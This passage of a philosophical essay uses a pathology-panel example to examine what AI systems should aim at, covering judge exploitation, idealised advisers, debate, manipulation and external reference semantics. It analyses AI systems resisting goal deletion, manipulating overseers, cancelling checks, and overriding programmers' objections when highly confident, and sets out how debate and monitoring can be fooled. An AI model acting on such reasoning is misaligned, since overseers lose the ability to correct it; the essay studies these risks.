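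A ceiling on the score rules this out, and yes-or-no verdicts have one by design, which favours the crude panel. But the ceiling doesn't limit the harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that has no incentive to take account of huge losses because its developers clip its rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, which is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at every training step so that a fixed template is less likely to satisfy the judge. This reduces what a system can gain from learning the judge's habits, but the remaining criteria can still be wrong.

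A hospital could adopt all of these measures and have its system aim gently at what an uninfluenced panel, as of a fixed date, would say about untouched samples. The system would still repeat all 55 of the panel's errors, because the panel made them on ordinary samples when nobody was trying to fool it.

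## Aiming at what the experts would say after correction

A hospital employs pathologists for their judgment, but they sometimes make mistakes. If the staff learned that a staining fault had caused the panel's 45 false alarms, nobody, including the pathologists, would want a system to keep treating those 45 healthy patients because the panel had flagged them. The corrected verdict is therefore clearly better than the plain verdict.

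It also keeps some of the plain verdict's advantages. The standard still comes from people, and the hospital still doesn't have to define the disease. The approach works for questions that have no microbe or gene behind them as well. Patients can be misinformed about whether a treatment is worth its side effects, and it makes sense to correct the misinformation even if no laboratory could test their answer. Loeb (1995) explains why philosophers find this kind of idea attractive as an account of what is good for a person. A person's good should have something to do with what motivates them, but their motivations are a poor guide to it when they have the facts wrong. Looking to what would motivate them if they had the facts right seems to avoid this problem while keeping the connection to motivation.

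### Ideal advisers and Fred's diamond

Henry Sidgwick considered a version of the idea in 1874, suggesting that a person's future good is what they would want now if they accurately foresaw where every course of action open to them led. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, traces the idea from Sidgwick to Peter Railton. In 1986, Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

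Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory of 1952 is similar. Under it, an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knew all the non-moral facts, could imagine them vividly and had no personal stake. Firth's observer can be a stranger, whereas Railton's adviser is an improved version of the person being advised. The corrected panel is more like Railton's adviser, because it starts from these particular pathologists and how they use the word "disease".

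*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned the idea into a proposal for AI. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. The proposed AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

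Yudkowsky pictured this as approximating a series of upgrades. The AI predicts what would happen if someone put new knowledge into a person's mind, let the person think for a year, or watched their opinions develop over fifty years. Because such predictions could go wrong, he suggested measuring how far they stray. "Distance" is short if the actual person would readily agree once someone explained the result, and long if the person would find it incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself. When the result gets too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. The distance is very short for the panel's 45 false alarms, since the pathologists would change their minds as soon as they heard about the stain.

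Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explain why this approach might suit a very powerful system. They imagine a genie that will enforce any moral theory literally and everywhere, and they find that the familiar theories all lead to bad outcomes. A genie told to minimise suffering, for example, could painlessly kill everyone. They recommend theories based on ideal preferences, which don't require programmers to write down everything people care about.

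The LessWrong essay distinguishes ideal-adviser theories from Yudkowsky's proposal. The theories try to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so a single clear counterexample is a serious problem for them. Yudkowsky proposes a method for finding out what people value, which can be useful without being right every time. A hospital that asks for corrected verdicts faces the same choice. It can treat the verdicts as very good evidence about the disease, in which case the disease is the target, or as the target itself, in which case the corrected panel can't be wrong.

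### When the best opinion makes something true

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the classic version of this choice. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast and applies it to judgment in general. People's best judgments about a concept may *determine* its extension, or they may only *track* an extension that something else has fixed. The judgments could match the facts perfectly in either case.

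Wright has a test for telling them apart, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out in detail. Let $C$ be a description of good conditions for judging, $S$ a person and $F$ a quality such as being red. The test starts from what Wright calls a provisional equation:

$$C \rightarrow (x \text{ is } F \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F)$$

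The equation means that, in good conditions, a thing is $F$ exactly when the person judges that it is. Wright holds that best opinion determines the extension of $F$ only if the equation meets four requirements.

- It must be knowable a priori, which means that anyone who has the concept can see that the equation is true by thinking about it, without doing experiments.
- $C$ must be substantial. It has to describe the conditions, and "whatever it takes to judge correctly" isn't a description.
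- $C$ must not presuppose any facts about which things are $F$.
- There must be no better explanation of why the equation meets the other three conditions. Pain meets them, but only because people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain.

Redness passes because anyone who has the concept of red knows that things which look red in Wright's conditions are red. Those conditions include an attentive observer with normal eyesight, a surface in full view and the light of a cloudy summer's day at noon. Being pear-shaped fails for two reasons. An observer has to look at an object from several sides to judge its shape, so $C$ must require that the shape stay the same in the meantime, which presupposes facts about shape. (Having several observers look at once may solve that problem.) More importantly, when how a shape looks disagrees with how it measures, we go by the measurement. People learn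 from experience that careful looking and careful measuring usually agree, and they couldn't have worked it out from the concept.

A disease with a hidden cause fails for the same reason. Suppose $C$ requires certified pathologists, a fresh slice of tissue, the best available stain and an hour for discussion. This description is substantial, but nobody can tell from the meaning of the word "disease" that pathologists never make mistakes in those conditions. Someone would have to check, and might well find mistakes. So the corrected panel tracks the disease, however accurate it becomes.

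The hospital could try to rule out mistakes by adding to $C$ that nothing prevents the pathologists from judging correctly. The equation is then certain to be true, but its truth no longer depends on anything about pathologists. It would be just as true of a coin tossed "in conditions where it lands heads only for diseased samples". A system with this target has to find out which samples are diseased before it can tell whether the conditions hold, so the instruction to consult the corrected panel doesn't help it.

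Clauses of this kind are easy to overlook. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, discusses Wright's attempt to apply the test to intentions. It seems obvious that attentive people who aren't deceiving themselves know what they intend, but "aren't deceiving themselves" excludes more or less anything that would make them wrong. "Unbiased", "properly trained" and "not misled" can have the same effect in an instruction to an AI. Unlike a new stain or a list of known artefacts, "remove all the errors" isn't a correction that anybody can specify.

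The notes also report an objection from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks Wright's test is too easy to pass. People believe that a tomato is red because it is red. If the concept of red alone made being red equivalent to being judged red in good conditions, they would believe it is red because they judge it to be red in good conditions, which explains nothing. The objection assumes that equivalents of this kind can replace each other in explanations, and a defender of Wright can deny this assumption. If Johnston is right, best opinion settles even fewer questions than Wright thought.

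Values may be different. According to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, philosophers who idealise people's responses typically take the ideal response to *constitute* the fact about what someone has reason to do, which puts them on Euthyphro's side. A hospital could reasonably take the same view of whether a treatment is worth its side effects, and treat what informed patients would say as settling the question.

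### Corrections that change the case

Even a well-specified correction can give the wrong answer if making it changes what people are judging. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, found this mistake in several theories of knowledge and in some versions of the ideal-observer theory. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, illustrates it with a shy chameleon that blushes red whenever people look at it. If "red" means "would look red to normal observers in good light", the chameleon is red even while it sits unobserved and green on its leaf.

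Some medical cases are like the shy chameleon, in that examining the patient changes the fact in question. Surgeons sometimes diagnose a small growth by cutting all of it out. If a system asks what the panel would say about a patient after the fullest possible examination, the answer may be that the patient has no growth, since the examination removed it. Wright designed his provisional equation to avoid this problem by putting $C$ first, which limits the equation to cases where the good conditions actually hold. That works, but the equation then doesn't cover patients whom nobody has examined, who are the ones the hospital wants its system to find. A more useful repair is to ask what the fully informed panel would say about the patient *as he was before the examination*.

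A correction can also change the judges so much that their choices no longer suit the people they were before. Suikkanen's example is a squash player who can't shake hands after a defeat without losing his temper and hitting his opponent. A perfectly rational version of him would shake hands, so "do what your rational self would do" is bad advice. Michael Smith's solution is to treat the rational version as an adviser and ask what he would want the *actual* player to do, which is to stay away from his opponent. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* describes the same reason for turning to an adviser, which is that the actual person may have reasons that exist only because they aren't ideal.

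Fully informed pathologists would never order another test, because they would already know the result. They also wouldn't ask for second opinions or audit the AI system. A system that does what the fully informed panel would *do* therefore has a reason to cancel every check that the actual pathologists rely on. A system that does what the informed panel would *advise* can keep the checks, because people who know that their colleagues make mistakes would presumably recommend some checks.

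The same thing can happen with rules. Suikkanen discusses Nicholas Southwood's theory that an act is wrong if perfectly rational deliberators would agree to live by a code that forbids it. Such people would never settle disagreements by coercion, and they would all know it, so they would have no use for a rule against it. They would even have a slight reason to leave the rule out, since every extra rule takes effort to teach. Likewise, a panel that never made mistakes would have no use for a procedure for reporting them. Southwood considered letting the ideal people decide how they would live *if* they were in our circumstances, but he gave that up, partly because it makes their duties in their own world depend on how people behave in ours. A hospital can still ask the corrected panel for guidelines meant for fallible staff, because it doesn't need a theory of right and wrong.

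### The order of corrections

The result can also depend on the order of the corrections. The philosopher David Sobel raised this problem in 1994 for theories that define a person's good as what they would choose with full information about the lives open to them. He argued that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's judgment of another. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replied that he knows he would think heroin was a great idea if he became addicted, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving it to him. He would rather have his present values judge the experience. This approach still requires someone to decide which changes of mind count as corrections and which as damage.

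The corrected experts can't decide what counts as a correction, because nobody knows who they are until that has been decided. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2004 that a person can't choose a definition of wisdom by asking what a wiser self would choose, since answering that question already requires a definition. He proposed starting with the person's current judgment, making some improvements, asking the improved person what to do next, and repeating until nothing changes.

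Unfortunately, the process can have more than one endpoint. Suppose the panel adopts a new test only if it agrees with the current verdicts on at least 95% of the 1,000 samples. Three tests are available. A new stain corrects 48 of the panel's 55 errors (all 45 false alarms and 3 of the 10 missed cases) and changes none of its correct verdicts, so it agrees with the panel on 95.2% of samples. A genetic test is always right, so it agrees on only 94.5%. A faulty blood test repeats all the panel's errors and adds 40 more, so it agrees on 96%.

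If the panel tries the stain first, it adopts the stain. The genetic test then agrees with the panel's improved verdicts on 99.3% of samples, so the panel adopts that too and ends up with no errors. It would now reject the blood test. But if the panel tries the blood test first, it adopts that test instead. The stain then agrees with the panel's verdicts on only 91.2% of samples, and the genetic test on only 90.5%. The panel rejects both and is left with 95 errors, however many times it reconsiders the tests.

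The LessWrong essay considers a way of combining such results, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, who have developed along different paths, and lets them vote and trade as in a parliament. This wouldn't help here, because the parliament would be evenly split. The three tests can come in six orders, and if the panel reconsiders rejected tests, three orders lead to no errors and the other three lead to 95 errors. The hospital could find out which half was right by following the patients for a few years, but then it would be using the disease to choose between corrected panels.

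### Corrections carried out and corrections simulated

The original panel's judgments gave no way to distinguish system B, which tracks the disease, from system C, which repeats all the panel's errors and adds 55 of its own. Now suppose the hospital prepares the 1,000 samples again with the new stain, and the pathologists judge them afresh without seeing the systems' answers.

| System | Agreement with the original panel | Agreement after the new stain | Accuracy about the disease |
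|---|---|---|---|
| A (its earlier answers) | 100% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| B | 94.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| C | 94.5% | 89.7% | 89% |

B still disagrees with the panel about the 7 diseased samples that the pathologists miss even with the new stain. C disagrees about the 55 samples it always got wrong and the 48 on which the panel has now changed its mind. In general, if a correction fixes $r$ of the panel's errors and leaves its right verdicts alone, B's agreement is $(945 + r)/1000$ and C's is $(945 - r)/1000$, so the gap between them grows with each error fixed.

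The hospital could have learned this much more cheaply. If it picks 3 of B's 55 disputed samples at random and prepares only those again, the chance that the panel sticks to its verdict on all three is

$$\frac{7}{55}\cdot\frac{6}{54}\cdot\frac{5}{53} \approx \frac{1}{750}.$$

The panel sticks to its verdict on all of C's disputed samples. It matters who picks the samples, though, because a system that chose them itself could pick the few disputes it expected to win.

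In Yudkowsky's basic method, which he explains in the LessWrong comments, the AI models how a person decides, replaces the person's beliefs in the model with its own, and runs the model again. This works for a man who is about to drink bleach because he thinks it's water, as long as the AI knows it's bleach. But if C does this to the panel, the simulated pathologists receive all of C's beliefs about the samples and so agree with C on all 1,000. If B does it, they agree with B on all 1,000. Both systems can sincerely report that a better-informed panel would side with them on every sample. A hospital that thought B and C equally likely to be the good system therefore has no reason to change its mind.

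Simulated corrections can still be useful. B's simulation is correct, and a hospital that already had good reason to trust B could save a lot of work by relying on it. The hospital can also test a system by asking it to predict what the panel will say after a correction, then carrying out the correction on a random selection of samples. But a good record of predicting the panel's judgments after new stains is weak evidence that the system can predict how pathologists would judge after fifty more years of study, a prediction nobody can test.

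Yudkowsky saw the danger when people do the extrapolating. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought a powerful AI was different, because granting Fred a wish that would kill him isn't helping. He still wanted some protection, and one possibility was a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answers only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off at any time before the final start, but they must not steer it towards results they liked.

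Yudkowsky himself pointed out a weakness in the Last Judge. People from 1800 would have found much of life in 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress, so a judge from today might veto a good future. Pathologists might likewise reject a correct diagnosis because it looks absurd to them. Yudkowsky's general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. The hospital can follow that rule with the stain, but not with a correction that exists only inside the system.

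### Debate, critique and decomposition

Often there is no new stain, and the only way to correct people is to give them better arguments. AI systems can supply these, and the correction is still real when a machine has helped with it. But arguments can also make people worse judges, as happened to the evaluators in the experiments on misleading answers.

Akbir Khan and colleagues published the best-known early success in 2024. Two AI debaters who had read a story defended different answers to a question about it before judges who hadn't read it. The debaters could quote from the story. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate, while weaker AI judges went from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. However, the design made the judges' task easier by giving them verified quotations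 to rely on.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) later tested whether judges change wrong beliefs or only keep the right ones they already had, by taking account of what they believed before the debate. It also tested having several people judge the same debate. Debate improved the human judges' accuracy. Consultancy, where a single AI expert argues for one answer, made no real difference (51.25% before and 48.75% after). With AI judges, the results depended on the model. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could be chance. This is awkward for developers, who would like to use AI judges because people are slow and expensive.

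*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about AI judges. It compares the labels a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy, and after seeing the answer alone, and finds that debate works best. Developers train models on such labels, so better labels could improve what the models learn.

Critique is simpler than debate because one model points out flaws in an answer and a person then decides. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. If models get better at criticising faster than their answers get harder to criticise, people can keep up with stronger systems for longer.

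Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure such races in 2025. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, rated both on the chess Elo scale, and examined four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding backdoors in code, and a war game. They then calculated how often a chain of oversight would succeed if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which then became the next overseer. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which a chess player would expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% of the time in the other games. All the rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Even at the debate rate, an expert panel would be right only about half the time about whether to trust a system, which would give patients little reassurance.

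Long arguments can also hide errors. A debater can break a question into smaller claims until each is simple enough for a person to check. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into a hundred claims that are all hard to check, one of which is false. The opponent may know that something is wrong and still be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

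*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a theoretical solution. One debater, Alice, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. Suppose Bob is sure that exactly one of Alice's hundred claims is false but has no idea which. Under the old rules he had to find it, but now he can give each claim a probability of 99%. Alice can't expect to gain by challenging him unless she can tell the false claim from the true ones better than he can.

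The paper proves that an honest Bob can beat any incorrect argument from a dishonest Alice. For an honest Alice to win, her argument has to be stable, which means roughly that small errors in Bob's probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. If no stable argument exists, the protocol stays safe but stops being useful, because Alice can't establish a truth she knows. Pathologists would presumably prefer this to a protocol that a dishonest Alice could win, but the disputed samples might be the ones for which a stable argument is hardest to find.

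*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debater can follow all the rules, argue for the right answer and still pursue a hidden aim through what it chooses to disclose in the transcript. A panel that adopts tests one at a time would have the same problem if its adviser described each test accurately but decided which one came first.

### Persuading experts of false philosophy

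All these experiments have an answer key, so the researchers can tell whether a debate made the judges more or less accurate. Some questions for a corrected panel have no answer key. Pathologists may disagree about whether a growth that will never harm the patient is a disease, and that is partly a philosophical question. A system could persuade them of a false answer, and nobody would recognise the mistake. To rule this out, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy, and philosophers don't agree on that.

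The system could steer a listener without a single bad argument, using only remarks that an honest speaker might make. Suppose that, at each turn in a conversation, it generates five reasonable remarks, each of which would shift the listener's opinion by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the system always makes the remark that shifts the opinion furthest in the target direction, the average shift is 1.16 per turn, or about 116 after 100 turns. Remarks chosen at random would typically have moved the opinion by about 10, in either direction.

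One proposed defence is to have another AI of equal ability listen in. Recognising a manipulative remark takes about as much skill as choosing one, and after a few turns the listener should detect that every remark has pushed the same way. But a good argument for a true conclusion also pushes the same way each turn, and the listener hears only the remarks the speaker made, so it can't compare them with the four discarded each time. A listener that has all the speaker's information can at least predict the shift and disregard it, but a hospital has no such listener if its best system is the speaker.

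Filtering also has a drawback for the pathologists. They change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, and a filter that treats unexpected opinions as signs of manipulation would flag a real discovery. The profession's beliefs would then depend on what the filter's designers had thought plausible.

A hospital could therefore accept only corrections whose reliability someone can check without relying on the panel's opinion or the system's. It could adopt a stain after comparing its results with autopsies, and perhaps a form of debate after it had worked well on questions with known answers. It would exclude arguments about what a disease is, so the pathologists' current view on that would remain part of the target even if mistaken.

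## Aiming at the kind of thing the experts had in mind

A pathologist who learns from an autopsy that she cleared a diseased sample will say that she made a mistake, not that the patient was healthy until the autopsy. Pathologists also ask for second opinions, re-examine old slides when a better stain comes out, and publish their own miss rates. None of this would make sense if their verdicts determined who was ill. They are trying to find out who is ill, so a system that only repeats their verdicts, even with a list of corrections applied, gives them less than they wanted.

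A system that aims at the underlying kind would treat even the 7 diseased patients whom the panel turns away after the new stain. The hospital would also no longer have to decide which changes of mind count as corrections, because a correction is whatever brings a verdict closer to the facts about the disease. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had the same ambition for AI in general. He called an AI that reliably benefits people "Friendly", and a perfect one would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

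We may be able to give a system a goal that nobody fully understands. Burge's patient could think about arthritis without fully understanding it, and the same may be possible for something that nobody fully understands.

### Newton's limits and Burge's sofas

Isaac Newton needed limits when he developed the calculus. The sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on get as close to 1 as anyone likes, so their limit is 1. Newton was often right about particular limits, but his attempts to explain what a limit is were confused, and nobody else at the time could do better. The modern definition goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the nineteenth century. A sequence $a_1, a_2, \dots$ has the limit $L$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $N$ such that

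$$|a_n - L| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > N.$$

Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, takes Newton to have already been thinking about limits. If so, people can think about something that nobody has mastered, and they don't need an expert to defer to, since Newton couldn't have deferred to Cauchy, who was born after Newton died.

In another of Greenberg's examples, which is closer to the panel, a few people's sense of taste responds to salty things and also to very cold, acidic things with a metallic texture. Nobody has noticed, because the difference hardly ever matters. It can still be plausible that these people are thinking about saltiness and are occasionally wrong about it. Likewise, the pathologists can have the disease in mind even though "looks diseased to these particular pathologists" fits their record better.

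Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, asks what makes it true that a man who takes the train because it is safe is thinking of safety and not, say, comfort. Most theories answer that he has a disposition, such as a tendency to draw the right conclusions or sort things correctly. These theories struggle to explain people who seem to have the thought without the disposition. Greenberg proposes that thinking with a concept means being responsible to its standards, whether or not one tends to meet them. On this view, the panel's 10 missed samples are mistakes even if the pathologists would always miss them.

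Many things could make a person responsible to a standard, including a promise, a job, membership of a community and perhaps an evolutionary history. Greenberg only sketches the view, and it isn't obvious which of these an AI system could have. A system that sorts tissue in a hospital does a job there in some sense, but a thermometer does too, so having a job in that sense may not be enough to make the system responsible to a standard.

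What Newton had in mind is also less clear than it looks. He and Leibniz worked with infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, points out that they might have rejected Cauchy's definition as wrong-headed, and that Abraham Robinson and others later made infinitesimals rigorous. Perhaps that is what Newton was after. For an ordinary sequence the choice makes no difference, because Robinson's account and Cauchy's give the same limit. But other concepts turn out to have several conflicting candidate kinds, or none.

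Burge's sofa example, from 1986, goes further than his arthritis example. A fluent English speaker has always used the word "sofa" like everyone else. She then begins to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, not furniture for sitting on. She offers this as a hypothesis that people could test, and eventually she believes it. She isn't deferring to anyone, because she knows what other people think sofas are and believes they are wrong. But she is still talking about sofas, because otherwise her theory wouldn't contradict theirs.

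Greenberg says she has arguably lost her mastery of the concept, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* treats her as fully grasping it and having an unusual theory. Greenberg adds that Burge's argument doesn't require the rest of the community to keep believing the usual account, so everyone could be wrong about sofas.

An AI system could reject the textbook account of a disease in the same way and still be pursuing the goal that the pathologists gave it. This is the main attraction of aiming at the underlying kind, but it is also alarming. The system could announce that the disease was really something nobody had imagined and begin treating people for it, and its claim would be no more radical than the woman's claim about sofas.

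### Reference without deference

Cappelen and Deutsch would not be surprised that the woman can refer to sofas without deferring to anyone. They argue against the view that people who know little about arthritis can use the word "arthritis" for it only if they defer to experts. Their counterexamples are people who refer to arthritis without deferring to the actual experts. Some believe that religious gurus are the experts and defer to them. Others know who the experts are but refuse to defer because they see experts as part of a machinery of oppression. Some subjects, such as tallness, have no experts. One of the two philosophers was once on a plane with all the world's experts on quotation, and if it had crashed, everyone else could still have talked about quotation.

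They also ask which experts people are supposed to defer to. A linguist may know all about the word "arthritis" and nothing about joints. One of the world's leading arthritis specialists may speak English as a second language and wrongly think that the word covers conditions outside the joints, so she knows less about the word than an ordinary doctor does. The relevant experts can't be defined as the specialists who use the word correctly, because correct use would have to be settled before anyone could identify them, and they are supposed to be the ones who settle it.

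This matters when a panel of pathologists objects to a system's diagnosis. The system may know better if they are talking about the disease, but not necessarily if they are talking about how their profession uses the word.

Cappelen and Deutsch also reject the weaker idea, found in Saul Kripke's work, that a speaker must at least *intend* to use a word as other people do. Their counterexample is Alfred, an anarchist whose neighbour tells him about a new baby called Alpha. Alfred announces that he defers to nobody and will mean whatever he wants. But when he then complains that Alpha screams all night, he is plainly talking about the neighbour's baby. In their view, a causal history running back through the neighbour to the baby connects his use of the name to everyone else's.

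Someone might object that Alfred defers in his behaviour, whatever he says about it. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that they can imagine Alfred refusing any behaviour the objector picks and doing something else to compensate.

The best reply is to look at what Alfred does when he turns out to be wrong. Suppose the screaming comes from a different baby. If Alfred says "so it wasn't Alpha", he accepts that a fact about the neighbour's child determines whether he used the name correctly. If he insists that the screaming baby is Alpha, whatever its parents call it, and never gives this up, he may no longer be talking about the neighbour's child. Greenberg describes a very weak form of deference that fits this case, in which a speaker belongs to a community and does not cling to a deviant usage against clear evidence. Alfred can meet that condition while denouncing deference, and meeting it may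 be the "something else" that he does to compensate.

This reply seems right, but it leaves the experts with very little authority. Someone can be answerable to the shared use of a word and still think, like the woman with the theory of sofas, that everyone is wrong about the thing it stands for. Greenberg himself calls deference "a red herring". So pathologists gain no power over what a system concludes about their patients just because it uses their word with their meaning.

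A goal also differs from a word in a public language. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that if Bob uses "dog" for cats, Max can't make his own word "dog" mean cat just by intending it to mean whatever Bob means. But a developer can easily build a system that pursues whatever Bob calls a dog. Their argument therefore supports the view that "this disease" in the instruction "treat this disease" ordinarily refers to the underlying kind, but it doesn't show that a system given that instruction will target the disease.

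### Goals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky's design for giving a system such a target is called external reference semantics. The system treats the description of its goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, much as an astronomer treats a description of a planet. He distinguishes three ways a system could think of its goal.

The AI could aim at whatever its memory contains under "disease". It can then replace that entry with something no patient has and count that as a cure. Yudkowsky calls this a wireheading failure because the AI achieves the indicator of success instead of success itself.

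The system could aim at a fixed description, such as "cells with features 1, 2 and 3". Editing its memory no longer helps, because the patients still have those cells. But the description is now correct by definition, so the system has a reason to stop anyone from improving the description. Suppose it has three goals and a programmer wants to delete one. It stops her, because it expects to achieve all three of its present goals if it does and only two if it lets her go ahead.

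The AI could instead aim at the disease itself and treat the description as its best current account, with, say, a 92% chance of being right. It would then have a reason to accept improvements to the description and no reason to tamper with its memory.

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the system's description of its goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. If the plan always fails when the description is wrong, it has an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. Doubt about the description doesn't affect most choices, because it lowers the value of every plan by the same proportion. It does matter when a plan would cut the system off from people who could improve the description. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that can ask its programmers has a 90% chance of choosing correctly between two accounts of its goal, while one that can't ask has a 50% chance. Silencing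 the programmers would therefore make the system less likely to achieve its goal.

The system needs no separate goal of obeying people, and Yudkowsky thought such a goal would be dangerous. In one of his imagined conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he protests, it concludes that its real goal is his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain. A later version of the AI accepts the correction at once, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest, so its willingness to be corrected is not much use. The last version checks before acting, because a ten-second delay does little harm and would save the Midwest if the AI is wrong.

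A developer could easily build something that only resembles this design by giving a system several candidate goals, attaching a number to each, calling the numbers probabilities and raising them whenever an expert presses a button. Yudkowsky points out that the numbers might just as well be the strengths of several desires, whatever the developer calls them. Unless the developer is very careful, the goals will probably turn out to be proxies for whatever signal adjusts them. The system would then aim to get the button pressed, so its target would again be the experts' plain verdict, and it would have every incentive to manipulate the person pressing the button.

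To avoid this, the system has to believe that the experts know something about the goal and that this knowledge causes what they say. But such a system will also form its own opinions about the goal. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic system whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that it is "Travelly" to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. After thousands of these statements, the system will probably have some expectation about vehicle 4,145 before anyone mentions it. If a programmer then says, with a stated confidence of 0.001%, that this vehicle should travel at 39, the system will still think 40 is more likely.

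The programmers could prevent this only with a strange definition, on which the right speed is whatever they say it is and doesn't exist until they say it. A system with that definition could get any answer it liked by controlling what they say. If the system instead believes that the right speed exists independently of their answer, they are protected from this manipulation, but the system can also disagree with them.

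### What an objection is worth

Yudkowsky works through an example of how such a system should respond to its programmers. It is considering an act that it thinks is 90% likely to be good. It believes that the programmers approve of 80% of good acts and 1% of bad ones, and that they object to 90% of bad acts and only 0.01% of good ones. Otherwise they say nothing. Among 100,000 equally likely possibilities, this gives:

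| Programmers' response | Act is good | Act is bad | Chance that the act is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approve | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| They object | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| They say nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

An objection therefore makes the act 99.90% likely to be bad. Either approval or objection leaves the system almost certain about the act, even though it began with a strong opinion. Silence is weak evidence that the act is good, because the programmers are more likely to comment on bad acts.

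The table also shows how this system differs from one that merely wants approval. Weighted by how often each response occurs, the three probabilities in the last column average exactly 90%, which is where the system started. The system can therefore expect asking to make it better informed, but not more favourable to the act. A system that wanted approval for its own sake would bribe the programmers to approve of everything. This system would learn nothing from bribed approval, because it would be equally likely for good and bad acts, so the probability would stay at 90%.

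The next calculation is not Yudkowsky's, although it uses his figures for how often programmers object. By Bayes' theorem, an objection multiplies the odds that an act is good by

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9000}.$$

Odds of 9 to 1 become 1 to 1,000, as in the table. Now suppose that the system knows much more and starts out 99.999% sure that the act is good. Its odds are 99,999 to 1, and an objection reduces them to about 11 to 1, so the act is still about 91.7% likely to be good. The programmers are as reliable as they were, but if the system starts out more than about 99.989% sure, their objection no longer makes the act more likely to be bad than good.

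Yudkowsky's programmers almost never object by mistake, but the pathologists in the panel example flag 5% of healthy samples and 90% of diseased ones. Their flag therefore divides the odds that a sample is healthy by only 18. A system that gave a sample a 95% chance of being healthy would still give it about a 51% chance after the panel flagged it.

If a second programmer with the same record objects independently, the chance that the act is good falls from 91.7% to about 0.1%. But the second objection is much weaker evidence if both programmers learned the same mistaken rule, as pathologists who trained together may well have.

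A system might also stop when it still thinks an act is probably good. Among ten million acts that it is 99.999% sure are good, 100 are bad. The programmers object to 90 of these and to about 1,000 of the good ones. If the system overrides every objection, it carries out those 1,000 good acts and 90 bad ones. It should stop if the average bad act does more than about 11 times as much harm as a good one does good. This is somewhat reassuring when the bad acts are catastrophic, but the system has to estimate the harm and may get that wrong too.

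All of this assumes that the system's confidence is justified. Suppose that only 90% of the acts it is so sure about are good. The original table applies, and the programmers' objections are right 99.9% of the time, but the system overrides them anyway. The programmers can't tell this system from the well-informed one by watching it, because both report the same confidence and continue despite the same objection. Yudkowsky calls it a "philosophical crisis" when an AI breaks away from its programmers for good reasons, and describes this as something like "a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, except that the AI is right". The programmers may have no way of knowing whether the AI is right.

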